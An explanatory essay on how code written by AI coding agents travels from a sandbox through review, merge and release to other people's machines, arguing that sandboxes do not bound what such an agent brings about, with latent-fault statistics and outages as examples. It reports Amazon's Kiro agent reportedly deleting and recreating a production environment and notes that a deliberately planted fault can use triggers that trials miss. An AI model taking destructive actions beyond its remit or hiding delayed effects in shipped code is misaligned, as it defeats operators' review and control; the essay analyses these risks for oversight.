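# AI-written code after it ships: delayed action beyond the sandbox

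## How AI-written code gets from a sandbox to the machines that run it

A coding agent is an AI system that reads, writes and tests code over many steps with little human input. It normally works inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a running process can read, change or contact. Other people may later run the agent's code outside that sandbox, on their own machines and with permissions the agent never had.

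Coding agents such as Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Jules are recent. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes in *When AI builds itself* how its own engineers came to use them. Until 2023, the engineers typed code by hand. Then they began to copy short snippets from chatbots into their editors, and from 2025 agents edited whole files themselves. Agents now also run the code they write and hand hours of work to other agents.

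Suppose a widely used open-source library (a package of functions that other programs call) contains a function that adds months to a date. A user reports that adding one month to 31 January gives 3 March. Because 31 February doesn't exist, the function carries the three extra days into March. The library's maintainers want it to return the last day of February instead, which takes perhaps four lines of code to fix.

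### From the session to the merge

A maintainer gives the bug report to a coding agent. The agent's software starts a sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer), and copies the library's source code into it. Inside the sandbox, the agent chooses which files to open and what to write. Whoever configured the sandbox has already decided what the agent can access, typically the copied files, the programs in the sandbox, a short list of internet addresses or none at all, and one credential for sending proposals to the project. At this point, the maintainer can still discard the edit by closing the sandbox.

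The agent then runs the library's tests, small programs that call a function with known inputs and compare the result with the right answer. It adds a new test for 31 January, and if any test fails, it edits the code and tries again, all without anyone needing to watch. SWE-bench, a standard software engineering benchmark, covers only this stage. A model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and has to produce a change that fixes the bug and passes the project's own tests. The benchmark run ends before any merge or release. Anthropic reports that models went from low single-digit scores to near the ceiling in two years.

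In a real project, the agent next opens a pull request, a formal request that the project take in the change. Agents now do this routinely. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as independently writing pull requests that modify production code, the code in systems that serve real users, at scale. With the pull request, the agent's work leaves the sandbox for the first time, as text on a hosting site such as GitHub. The agent's credential normally allows it only to propose changes. The project's own servers then run the tests again, often on several operating systems, so the new code already runs outside the agent's sandbox, though still in a restricted environment. A maintainer can stop the process by closing the request.

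Next, a reviewer compares the new lines with the old ones and approves the change, asks for revisions or rejects it. For four lines of date arithmetic this may take a few minutes, and it will catch some kinds of fault better than others. Some or all of the review may be automated. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge, and the company says human review has become a bottleneck as the volume of code has grown.

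Merging adds a proposed change to the project's shared code. On most projects only maintainers have permission to merge, and the hosting site can enforce conditions, such as a clean test run and one approval. Some projects let the site merge automatically once those conditions are met, in which case a rule that somebody wrote earlier determines when the merge happens. Once merged, the repair is part of the code from which every later change starts. Undoing it takes a second change, called a "revert", which normally goes through the same steps as the first. At this point, no user of the library has run the new code yet.

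### From the merge to execution

A build server turns the shared code into a package that other people can install. Depending on the language, it translates the source into machine instructions or just bundles the files, and it may add a cryptographic signature so that recipients can check where the package came from. In many projects, the server also holds a credential that the agent never had, which lets it publish under the library's name. The build mostly runs unattended, but a maintainer can still cancel it or discard the finished package.

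The release puts merged code on the machines that will run it. For a library, the maintainers, or a script acting for them, first publish the package to a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Projects that depend on the library then fetch the package and include it in their own releases. By a common convention, a repair that should change nothing else raises only the last part of the version number, say from 4.2.0 to 4.2.1, and many projects accept such versions without further checks. If the maintainers regret the release, they can withdraw 4.2.1 so that new installations will normally skip it, but this doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

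Much of the second hop happens by automatic update. Many projects ask for a range of versions ("4.2 or anything later in the 4 series") and will pick up 4.2.1 the next time they are built. Others specify an exact version and rely on a bot, such as GitHub's Dependabot, to open a pull request whenever a newer one appears. A person may approve that request, or the project may merge it automatically when its tests pass. Either way, a reviewer at this stage mainly sees one changed version number, because the four lines that the first reviewer read are in another project. Phones and desktop computers then receive the finished applications through app stores and system updaters, often overnight. Anyone along the way can refuse the update by specifying an older version or switching off automatic updates, but each person needs a reason to do so and has to act separately.

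Companies that run large services have more control over this last part than the library's maintainers do. They can use a staged rollout, which means releasing a change to a small share of machines first and then to more if nothing goes wrong. For example, a change might go to one server in a hundred, then one in ten, then all of them, while a person or a program watches the error rate. They can put new code behind a feature flag, a switch that turns part of a running program on or off without a new release. They can also perform a rollback, which returns running machines to an earlier version of the code.

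All of these controls belong to whoever operates the machines. Neither the maintainers of the date library nor the agent can roll back a bank's servers. Operators also don't use every control on every change. A company is more likely to put a flag around its own new feature than around a small repair in somebody else's library, which may arrive in the same release as a dozen others. A rollback restores the old code, but any wrong dates the new code has written to a database stay there until someone corrects them.

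The code finally runs when a payroll program calls the function to get the next payment date. In most common programming languages, a library function runs with the permissions of the program that calls it. If the payroll program can read salary records and send instructions to a bank, the four lines run with permission to do both. In a hospital's booking system, the same lines run with access to patients' appointments. Nobody decides to run the code at this point; the payroll program calls the function automatically at the end of the month. The agent's session may have ended weeks earlier. An operator can still stop the program or roll it back once somebody notices an odd date and traces it to the library.

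Some changes skip part of this path, and how much an agent can skip depends on access settings. Four Amazon employees told the Financial Times that Kiro, the company's coding agent, had caused an incident in December 2025 by pushing code to production. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, rejected that description in a statement to the technology site The Stack. It said Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise. In this case, it said, an engineer had been using a role with broader permissions than expected, which made the incident "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue."

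The two accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. An agent that uses an engineer's role can do whatever that role allows. If the role has direct access to production, the agent can skip review, merge and staged rollout unless another rule requires them. The damage seems to have been small, as Amazon said the event affected only one service, Cost Explorer. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, although The Stack points out that the company did not specify who counts as a peer.

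### How much new code AI writes

AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic and Google. The reported percentages vary considerably, partly because companies count code at different points between the sandbox and deployment.

As of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly said 90% or more, but that estimate includes scripts and experimental code, much of which presumably never reaches a customer. The lower figure is, if anything, an underestimate, because Anthropic's attribution has gaps. The lines not credited to Claude also include some that other software generated.

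The choice of what to count has caused confusion before. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once defended his prediction that AI would soon write 90% of code by saying this was already true within the company, then added that it was true "on many teams" but not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that those teams were a minority at the time, and that AI wrote closer to 50% of merged lines across the company. The highest figures describe individuals. Anthropic engineer Boris Cherny said in January 2026 that AI had written 100% of his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their*). There is no particular reason to doubt him, but he is only one engineer, and he heads Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

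Google measures the share of its new code that AI generates and its engineers approve. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, put that share at 75% on 22 April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code; Surveys Cover Other* (2026). It was 25% in October 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by*. Earlier in 2026, Anat Ashkenazi, the chief financial officer of Google's parent company, told investors that "agents" wrote about half of the company's code. Taken literally, that is a narrower category because it excludes autocomplete suggestions that engineers accept, but it is hard to tell whether she meant the distinction.

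Google may not update the series. In October 2026 Pichai said the percentage had lost its relevance and that the company now tracks productivity and quality (Fraga, 2026, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz*).

Microsoft's and Meta's numbers are weaker evidence. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, reportedly gave a range of 20 to 30% in 2025, which is old for this subject. Meta's figures, which MobileSyrup (2026) lists alongside Microsoft's, are internal targets, so they show what managers want rather than how much code AI wrote. Some divisions aimed for 55% of code changes to be "agent-assisted" by the end of 2025, though such changes may contain a lot of human typing. For 2026, one division expected 65% of its engineers to write 75% of their code with AI.

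Some companies have begun to publish measures other than the share of code that AI writes, and these need to be treated separately. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. That figure describes who directs the work, so it can be far lower than the share of lines of code that AI writes without contradicting it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) listed lines of code changed and experiments among the outputs of the company's research.

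In a survey by Sonar, a company that sells tools for checking code, 979 respondents who already used AI at work estimated that it had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, on average. In another survey, for the software company New Relic, 67% of 200 American technology managers put their organisation's share between 51 and 75%, counting code that AI had "significantly refactored" as well as code it had generated. Neither survey gives a figure for the software industry as a whole, and EconoTimes warns against averaging such numbers because the populations and definitions differ. *AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured public code directly and found that AI-generated code was already a substantial fraction of new code in the 1,000 most popular projects on GitHub.

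The total amount of code has grown along with AI's share of it. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. GitHub recorded roughly one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, and by the middle of 2026 it was recording 275 million a week. Those counts include a lot of code that only its owner will ever run. They also include changes like the date repair, which adds four lines to the total no matter how many machines install it.

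## When shipped code counts as the AI's action

When the payroll program calls the repaired date function, the agent that wrote the repair may have finished weeks earlier, and it never had access to anybody's salary. One way to describe this is that the agent produced some text and other people's machines later did something with it. Another is that the agent acted on those machines, late and at a distance. If the second description is right, a sandbox contains only part of what a coding agent does. The case for it goes like this:

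1. The agent determines in detail what the program does.
2. Once released, the program changes things outside the sandbox with no further choice by the agent and usually none by a person.
3. Whatever meets both conditions is a means by which the agent acts.
4. The sandbox limits the agent's process, not the program.

So the sandbox does not bound the agent's action.

An actuator is anything through which a system's output changes the world outside it, such as the motor in a robot's arm. Under this argument, a coding agent's actuators include its released programs, along with the commands it runs and the messages it sends. Saying that the agent "acts" through a released program means only that what happens on the payroll machine depends on what the agent wrote. It doesn't imply that the agent has intentions or deserves blame.

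### The premises

The more a request leaves open, the more the agent determines the program's behaviour. The bug report about the date library specifies only that 31 January plus one month must give the last day of February. It doesn't cover 29 February plus a year, or a negative number of months. The agent's four lines determine the results in those cases too, whether or not anyone has thought about them. A maintainer who spelled out every case in advance would determine much more of the result. At the limit, the agent would resemble a compiler, which produces every instruction the machine executes but doesn't decide what the program should do.

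The agent also never picks the inputs. The payroll company decided to call this function every month and to pay people on whatever date it returns. So premise 1 can only be that the agent sets the rule that turns inputs into outputs. That seems right for most agent-written code.

Premise 2 is true of the monthly payroll run, partly because the phrase "once released" excludes the earlier choices of the maintainer who merged the change and whoever published the package. A critic can fairly ask why those choices shouldn't count just because they came earlier, which is an objection to premise 3. A smaller problem is that the date function only returns a date, and the payroll program makes the payment. The premise holds for the two programs together, and the agent wrote a small part of one of them.

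Premise 4 is close to true by definition, because a sandbox restricts a running process and has nothing left to restrict once the session ends. The sandbox does influence the program somewhat, though indirectly, since an agent that can't see a hospital's database can't easily write code aimed at it. Released code may also run inside somebody else's sandbox, such as a browser tab, so the conclusion applies only to the agent's own sandbox. Other limits may well apply to the program, but the people who run it have to supply them, often without knowing that an agent wrote any of it.

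That leaves premise 3, which carries most of the weight and attracts the serious objections.

### The person who merges

The main objection is that a coding agent normally only proposes a change. A person with permission to merge looks at the change and accepts it. On this view, that person is the one who acts, much as a minister who signs a regulation issues it, whoever drafted the text.

The standard legal treatment of this structure is H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré's book *Causation in the Law* (1959). On their account, a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first person of responsibility for what follows. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, a new intervening act, and say it breaks the chain of causation. In *Kennedy (No 2)*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the principle to a man who had supplied a drug that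 the victim injected into himself. It held that the supplier had not caused the victim to inject the drug, because the victim had made a voluntary and informed decision. Summers's *Commonsense Causation in the Law* draws on experimental psychology to show that Hart and Honoré's two main principles, which single out abnormal events and human choices as causes, are empirically well founded.

If a merge is an intervening act of this kind, premise 3 fails for nearly all reviewed code. But the full formula, which *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021) quotes and criticises, has two further conditions. The second person must intend to exploit the situation the first created, and must not be acting in concert with the first. The maintainer of the date library doesn't fit, because they asked for the repair and merge it for the same purpose, which is about as close to acting in concert as a person and a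 coding agent can get. A thief who downloads the library and builds it into a program that robs payrolls would fit much better, and few people would say that the coding agent had stolen anything.

The maintainer's decision to merge may also not be "informed". Suppose the maintainer reads the four lines, sees the tests pass and doesn't notice that the function now gives a wrong answer for 29 February. They know that they are merging a date repair but not that they are merging a fault. The English Court of Appeal had to decide how much a person needs to know in the case of *Field*, where a man encouraged another to drink large amounts of whisky in the hope that it would kill him. The court upheld the conviction, accepting that the victim's decision to drink was not informed because he didn't know about the plan. *Novus Actus and Beyond* finds this strained, since the victim knew what he was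 drinking and how strong it was. The maintainer's case is easier whichever view of *Field* is right, because a maintainer who misses a fault lacks knowledge of the code itself, not just of somebody's motive for offering it.

So on Hart and Honoré's own terms, an approver who did not understand the code does not break the causal chain for harm that comes from what they missed, but does for harm they foresaw. If the pull request had warned that dates before 1970 would stop working, and the maintainer had merged it anyway, that consequence would be attributable to the maintainer.

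Courts treat a third party's carelessness, such as approving code without reading it, a little differently. According to CLIC, a Hong Kong legal information site, such conduct may break the chain of causation if it is deliberate or so unreasonable that it eclipses the original negligence. Merging a change to hospital dosing software unread might qualify, but approving four lines of date arithmetic after a minute's review, with every test passing, hardly would.

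The philosopher Joel Feinberg rejected Hart and Honoré's test. He proposed that the more predictable a person's act is, voluntary or not, the less it breaks the causal chain from earlier acts. A tidy pull request with a clean test run is very likely to get merged, so by this measure the merge does little to break the chain. But Feinberg also considered how strong a prompt the second person needed. If a slight, everyday prompt is enough, the act is mostly that person's own, and a pull request is a very slight prompt. His approach makes the matter one of degree, but it has no rule for weighing the two considerations, which point in opposite directions for an ordinary merge.

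Neither delay nor professional judgement automatically breaks the chain of causation. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover. Long afterwards, when doctors had ruled out any improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal, and doctors there carried it out. Their act was deliberate and informed, but the Court of Appeal held that a jury could still find that the attacker had caused his death, although the jury did not. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that doctors who provide an appropriate procedure don't displace the person who made it necessary. The analogy with a competent reviewer is limited, because Wallace meant to do grave harm, and courts extend causation further for intended harm than for accidents such as an honest coding error.

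Courts often reject another assumption behind the objection, that if the maintainer acts, the agent doesn't. When negligent medical treatment kills the victim of an assault, the attacker usually still counts as having caused the death, and the doctor may be criminally negligent too.

Causing something is different from being responsible for it. In his 2005 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also titled *Causation in the Law*, Honoré explains that causing harm is neither necessary nor sufficient for legal responsibility. An employer is responsible for damage from an employee's carelessness without having caused it, and a person can cause harm without breaking any rule and owe nothing. Animals, vehicles and fires can all be causes in law, but only human beings and institutions such as companies can be legally responsible. By that reasoning, a maintainer or their employer could be fully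 responsible for a month of wrong payment dates caused by an agent's four lines of code. Much of the objection's appeal comes from the thought that a person should be responsible for the merge, which is consistent with the argument about sandboxes.

The same entry distinguishes three uses of the idea of a cause: predicting what will happen under given conditions, explaining what did happen, and attributing outcomes to someone. Intervening acts matter for explanation and attribution. Whether a sandbox limits what an agent can bring about is a question of prediction, and for that purpose the maintainer is one more condition, someone who stops some faults and lets others through. If a share *p* of the agent's changes contain a harmful fault and reviewers catch a share *c* of those, then *p*(1 − *c*) of its changes are merged with a harmful fault, regardless of who is blamed. With 2% faulty and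 three quarters caught, that is one change in 200. A reviewer who caught every fault would limit the harm, but the limit would come from review, so the objection is a reason to care about review rather than to rely on the sandbox.

### Advice, blueprints, scheduled jobs and commands

Premise 3 may also count too many things as actions. If code is an action because of what happens after somebody else uses it, then so is a recipe, or a travel book that persuades a reader to emigrate. Honoré gave a good reason for a cut-off. Without one, a student's success in an exam would belong equally to the parents, the teacher, the doctor and whoever paid the grant.

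*Toward a Science of Intent* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) defines an action as six things taken together: an operation, the object it applies to, the content, the actor, the tool and the time. "Notify the customer" can mean drafting a message or sending it, and an organisation may allow an agent to do one and not the other. By this definition, the four lines in the sandbox are only content, and releasing them is an action. Armesto and Kolb also point out that steps which are each allowed can add up to a sequence that isn't, which is useful when considering how code moves from editing to merging to release. The definition can't settle whose action the release is, because it takes the actor as given.

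Premise 3 already excludes most advice, because it requires both detailed control and the absence of later choices, and advice usually involves neither. If a chatbot tells a payroll clerk to pay people on the last working day, the clerk understands the suggestion in the same terms they will use to carry it out, fills in the details, and can drop it next month. Proposals for "oracle" AI, which only answers questions, rely on this feature of advice.

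A blueprint is more like shipped code. An architect specifies the size of a beam to the millimetre, and people do say that an architect's mistake brought down a roof. But builders have to read the drawing and carry out each step, and a builder who sees a staircase ending in a wall will probably ring the architect, whereas a computer executes a faulty line as written. This difference disappears when a machine makes the part directly from a file, so a design file sent to an unattended printer seems much more like shipped code than like a drawing.

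If an agent schedules a job to delete files at 3 a.m. and its session ends at midnight, the deletion is still the agent's action. Delay alone therefore doesn't stop shipped code from being an action. But shipped code can differ from a scheduled job in what triggers it. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) separates scheduled jobs, which fire on their own, from files, which stay passive until another process reads them. A date library is passive. It runs only when called by a program that the agent did not choose and may know nothing about, and it runs with that program's permissions.

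A direct command takes effect at once, without passing through someone else's program. The best-known example is the Kiro incident at Amazon Web Services in December 2025, at least as its critics describe it. According to The Decoder's summary, the Financial Times's sources described a 13-hour interruption to a system that customers use. They said engineers had allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the tool decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment." According to The Stack, a senior employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that there had been two such outages, both small but "entirely foreseeable". Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that the outage mainly affected China.

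In its published reply, Amazon again blames the engineer's role and adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It says the event was confined to one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries, and it calls the report of a second event "entirely false." The company also called it a "coincidence" that AI tools were involved.

Amazon blames an abnormal condition, the overly broad role, while the newspaper's sources blame the choice to let an agent work alone. Each explanation applies one of Hart and Honoré's two principles to the same event. In its statement, Amazon disputes what it should learn from the incident, but not that Kiro made the change. It has a point about the lesson, since fixing the role would have prevented the damage whichever tool had used it. On either account, deleting the environment was Kiro's action in the thin sense of "act"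 that the argument needs, because nobody made a further choice between the command and its effect.

A later dispute at Amazon may be closer to a case of shipped code, but there is too little public evidence to be sure. Fortune (2026) reported in March that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times had originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC found that the reference had been removed before the meeting the document was meant for. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI and that the cause of that incident was unrelated to AI.

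Shipped code can count as an agent's action even though the agent no longer controls it. Someone who throws a stone through a window has broken it, despite having no control over the stone after letting go. Some people will still feel that code can't be part of an agent's action if it can't adapt. Kiro could have looked at the result of its command and tried something else, while the four released lines can't plan or change course. This limits what anyone could achieve through shipped code, particularly against a defender who responds, but acting doesn't require control to the end.

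Code can also contain a lot of its author's advance planning, written as conditions such as "if the account is empty, wait a day and try again." Some released programs fetch new instructions from a server or call a language model while they run, so their behavior isn't fixed at release. Being unable to adapt also has a drawback. The date function will return the same wrong date next month, whereas a live agent might stop if it saw salaries going out on the wrong day.

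### How formal definitions treat lasting effects

People who build controls for AI agents have recently had to define which outputs count as actions, because the definition determines when a control steps in. Most of their definitions would cover a merged code change, though some are so broad that they cover it too easily.

CAISI (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, asked the public in January for ideas on securing agent systems, which it describes as able to take autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. MeriTalk reported that the request covered only agents that can cause "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself." A merged repair is such a change. But the phrase sets the scope of the request and shouldn't be read as a theory of what counts as an AI's action.

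Under Maloyan and Namiot's explicit rule, an operation counts as a consequential action if its effect escapes the agent's process, if it persists beyond the session, or if it alters state that another principal (a person or program with its own identity) will later read. Opening a pull request meets all three conditions, even if the maintainer rejects it within the hour. The rule is much broader than premise 3, which requires a program that people have released and that does something. It even covers reading the owner's contacts, which changes nothing. This breadth makes sense because Maloyan and Namiot want a gate that can block an operation before anything happens, so the decision has to depend on what an output could lead to.

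Takashita (2026), in *Reachability, Not Observation*, sorts an agent's tools by how long their effects last. He had a commercial coding agent list every tool available to it in one session, 143 in all, and assign them to ten kinds of effect. The measure was whether the state that a tool leaves behind survives a reset of the agent's working context:

| What the tool leaves behind | Tools |
|---|---|
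| No lasting state (running a process, reading) | 72 |
| Files that last as long as the session | 5 |
| A message delivered to someone outside | 10 |
| A commit, a publication or a change to an outside service | 46 |
| A scheduled future activation of the agent | 4 |
| Another agent | 6 |

By this count, 66 of the 143 tools have effects that outlast a reset. The count is uncertain because the agent sorted the tools itself from their descriptions, and Takashita did not observe an actual reset. For the argument about shipped code, the bigger limitation is that the classification stops at the commit. An effect has to last to matter later, but many lasting effects never matter, and the classification puts a commit to an abandoned hobby project in the same row as one that ends up in a hospital's booking system.

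*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) makes a distinction that fills some of that gap, although it surveys a narrower problem, agents that save and reuse memories or skills. It defines state as anything that remains available after the event that produced it and can affect later reasoning or action. It then separates storing an object from letting it influence something. A note in memory has no effect until some process loads it, and permission to store the note isn't permission to act on it. Shipped code has the same two stages, since merging stores the change and execution gives it influence. Most projects have explicit rules about who may merge, but whoever installs the code decides who may execute it.

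*When the Machine Starts to Act*, a post about a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*, proposes a stricter test, with four criteria for when output becomes action. The system must be able to change something outside itself, it must choose the means, the consequences must be hard to undo, and they must matter to people. The date repair meets these criteria reasonably well once payroll runs, though a late salary is more often a nuisance than a catastrophe. A released change to a button's colour fails the last two. It would be odd to count only the date repair as an action when the agent made both changes by the same process. The criteria work better as a guide to which actions deserve close oversight.

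### Code never run, a script run once and a drive on Mars

Suppose an agent adds a function to a library, the maintainers release it, and no program ever calls it. Premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails, so the agent has not acted through that function, though the function would count under Maloyan and Namiot's rule. That seems right as a description of what happened, but it's less helpful to anyone deciding whether to merge the code, because nobody can tell yet which functions other people will call.

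It is harder to attribute the effects of a script that a user runs once. For example, someone who can't program asks an agent for a script to rename holiday photographs by date, and runs it. Two pictures taken in the same second get the same name, and the second overwrites the first. The user ran the script on purpose, with the agent's description in front of them, but they chose only the renaming. They had no way to see the overwriting, which the agent's code fully determined. The reasoning applied to the uninformed approver suggests that the renaming was the user's act, with the agent's help, and that the loss of the photograph was the agent's act. A programmer who read the script and saw the risk would have a larger share in the loss.

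The approvers knew most in the case of NASA's Perseverance rover. On 8 and 10 December 2025, the rover drove 210 and 246 metres respectively across Mars along routes Claude had planned, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs the rover. Claude used orbital images and slope data to identify hazards such as boulder fields and sand ripples, and to lay out waypoints, the fixed locations where the rover takes up its next instructions. Claude also wrote the commands in a language made for Mars rovers, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. It built the path from ten-metre segments, then criticised and revised its own work.

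JPL's engineers then ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover, checking more than 500,000 variables. NASA JPL says the route was created without input from human route planners, but Anthropic says the engineers made minor changes when they reviewed it. Ground-level photographs that Claude hadn't seen showed sand ripples more clearly on both sides of a narrow corridor, and the drivers divided the route more finely there before transmitting the plan. A signal took about twenty minutes to arrive, so the operators could not steer the rover during the drive on 10 December, which lasted two and a half hours. They could see only later how it went.

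Nearly everything in premises 1 and 2 applies. Claude determined most of the route, though engineers made some changes and the rover's own system steered it around obstacles between waypoints. After the plan was sent, Claude made no further choices, and no person could make one in time. Any restrictions on Claude's session on Earth did not constrain the rover on Mars.

The engineers were about as well informed as approvers can be. They had years of driving experience, a simulator built for this rover and pictures that Claude lacked. If approving a plan ever counts as the real act, it did here, and it would be unreasonable to hold anyone else responsible for the drive. Even so, the limits on what Claude's commands could do to the rover came from the simulation, the engineers and the onboard steering. Those limits are good but not perfect. Human experts planned every drive of an earlier rover,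 Spirit, and in 2009 it still got stuck in sand and never got out.

The engineers also knew which machine would run the commands, on which day and over what terrain. But a date library's maintainer who approves four lines of code has no simulation of the payroll system that will call them, and usually doesn't know that system exists.

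## How long a fault can lie dormant after release

Suppose the maintainers release the date repair in March 2026 with the fault its reviewer missed. Adding twelve months to 29 February should give 28 February of the next year, but the function returns 1 March. A company's contract system calls the function to add a year to each signing date, and for almost two years every result is right. On 29 February 2028, the system stores a renewal date that is one day late for every contract signed that day. Nothing looks wrong until 28 February 2029, when those contracts should renew and don't. A customer complains, and somebody spends a week tracing the problem to the library.

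Until that complaint, the library contained a latent defect, a fault in released code that has not yet had a visible effect. The defect's dormancy, the time from release to first visible effect, was almost three years.

The delay between release and repair has three parts, and different measures shorten each one. After release, the fault took almost two years to trigger because there was no 29 February in that time. A test for that date would have triggered it before the merge. The fault then went undetected for another year because nobody had a reason to check the database containing the wrong dates. A second program that recalculated the dates by another method could have caught them overnight. After detection, the repair took the week of tracing, plus the time needed for the maintainers to publish a new version, the company to install it and somebody to correct the stored dates.

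### Faults that need several conditions at once

Other faults are harder to find by testing because they need several ordinary conditions at once, while the date fault needs only one rare condition. Say a program fails only when traffic is heavy, a backup is running and one server is down. A careful tester starts from normal operation and changes one thing at a time, so that the cause of any failure is easy to identify. That gives four tests: normal operation, heavy traffic, a backup and a missing server. The program passes all four. But three conditions that can each be on or off have eight combinations. The program fails in one of the four that the tester never tried, so repeating the same tests for a month wouldn't find the fault.

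Three on/off conditions have only eight combinations, which are easy to test. Twenty have 1,048,576, whereas changing one condition at a time takes 21 tests. Testing every combination within each group of three takes far fewer than 1,048,576 runs, because each run sets all twenty conditions and so tests one combination for each of the 1,140 groups. Listing the right conditions is harder, because a tester who doesn't suspect the backup won't include it.

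Real use varies many conditions together, including ones that nobody listed, so a trial period on real machines can find faults that tests miss. A simple model gives a sense of how long the trial would have to be. The numbers are only illustrative. If traffic is heavy on one day in two, a backup runs on one day in six and a server is down on one day in ten, and the three are unrelated, they coincide with probability 1/2 × 1/6 × 1/10 = 1/120 on any given day. The chance that a trial of *n* days includes at least one such day is

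1 − (119/120)ⁿ

A seven-day trial has about a 5.7% chance of catching the fault. The chance rises to 22% over thirty days and 53% over ninety, and reaches 95% after about 358 days. Such faults take 120 days to appear on average, but 37% would still be dormant after that.

In this model, a fault that has not appeared for 100 days is as likely to appear the next day as it was on the first. In practice nobody knows the daily probability, so days without a failure are evidence of safety, but only weak evidence. After 100 such days, an operator can rule out with 95% confidence only faults with a daily probability above about 3%, which would appear about once a month or more often.

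The formula assumes that days are independent and that the probability never changes. Neither is quite true of real systems:

- Some triggers follow the calendar. A fault that appears only at the end of the month will show up in any 31-day trial, and a seven-day trial will usually miss it.
- Conditions can bunch together. A probability of 1/120 means about three bad days a year, and if a shop's three all fall in December, a week's trial in July has no chance of including one.
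- One condition can affect another. Operators tend to schedule backups for quiet hours, which makes the coincidence rarer than 1/120. A server that fails pushes its traffic onto the others, which makes heavy load more likely just when capacity is low.
- Systems change. Traffic grows and operators buy new hardware, so a fault that was very unlikely to appear in spring may be quite likely to by autumn.

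The model also applies only to accidental faults, because someone who plants a fault on purpose can choose a trigger that trials are unlikely to include.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of 12 November 2026

On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, lost access to their mailboxes for most of the day. According to the Associated Press, Microsoft said AI did not cause the outage, so it is evidence about shipped code in general. Microsoft published an unusually detailed account of the outage in a preliminary report on 15 November and a final report on 20 November.

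The fault behind the Microsoft 365 outage was almost four months old when the outage began. It arrived in July with a fix for Microsoft's networking gateway, according to buckleyPLANET's *What I'd take from last week's Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), which follows the preliminary report. The gateway is the set of servers through which users' connections reach Exchange Online and many other Microsoft 365 services. The fix went through the company's safe-deployment process and ran worldwide for more than three months with no issues.

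The fix had introduced a fault called lock contention. A lock makes a program's threads (parts of it that can run at the same time) take turns using shared data. When too many threads need the same lock, most have to wait. Under certain loads, the contention used up a server's processor time and memory until it stopped responding. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, where more threads can compete at once.

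Microsoft had tested the fix under load, but its labs tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores, and their traffic mix differed from real traffic. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, newer servers proved more vulnerable than the ones in the labs. The weaker machines were therefore the milder test for this fault, although an engineer might expect them to be the harsher one because they run out of capacity sooner.

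In its final report, Microsoft (2026) says the fault was triggered when planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the Exchange Online gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft says this combination was within normal operating parameters and would have been harmless without the defect. In its preliminary report, it had attributed the lost capacity, nearly 14% of the gateway's servers, to an unrelated issue the day before. The correction makes the coincidence look less like bad luck, because a company plans its own maintenance and can expect a traffic peak on any working day.

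Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved to the shared gateway at 01:07 UTC in an automated failover, a switch between sets of servers that Microsoft treats as routine. Over the next fifteen hours, the load rose gradually and isolated servers failed in some regions. Automated systems dealt with each failure, so users noticed little. At 16:03 Microsoft's monitoring detected a rise in connection problems, and the company dates the start of the incident to 16:20.

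From then on, the automatic response made things worse. Whenever a server stopped responding, the system sent its traffic to healthy servers, whose load rose until they failed too. Barriers between groups of servers should have contained the damage, but a separate problem stopped them from working. The failure spread through the gateway in less than two hours, and at the worst point more than 80% of its servers were unresponsive.

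Traffic collapsed suddenly, according to measurements by Kentik, a company that monitors internet traffic. CircleID's *How Microsoft’s Exchange Outage Cascaded Across the Globe* puts the start of the outage at 17:35, well after Microsoft's official start. Within 14 minutes, half of the 32 worst-affected locations were carrying less than half their normal traffic. Within an hour, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

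The fault lay dormant for nearly all of the time between release and repair. The collapse on 12 November came 104 to 134 days after the release, depending on the date in July. Detection took up to fifteen hours if counted from the isolated failures earlier that day, because automation kept hiding the symptoms, but only minutes if counted from when many users lost their connections. Repair took about a day.

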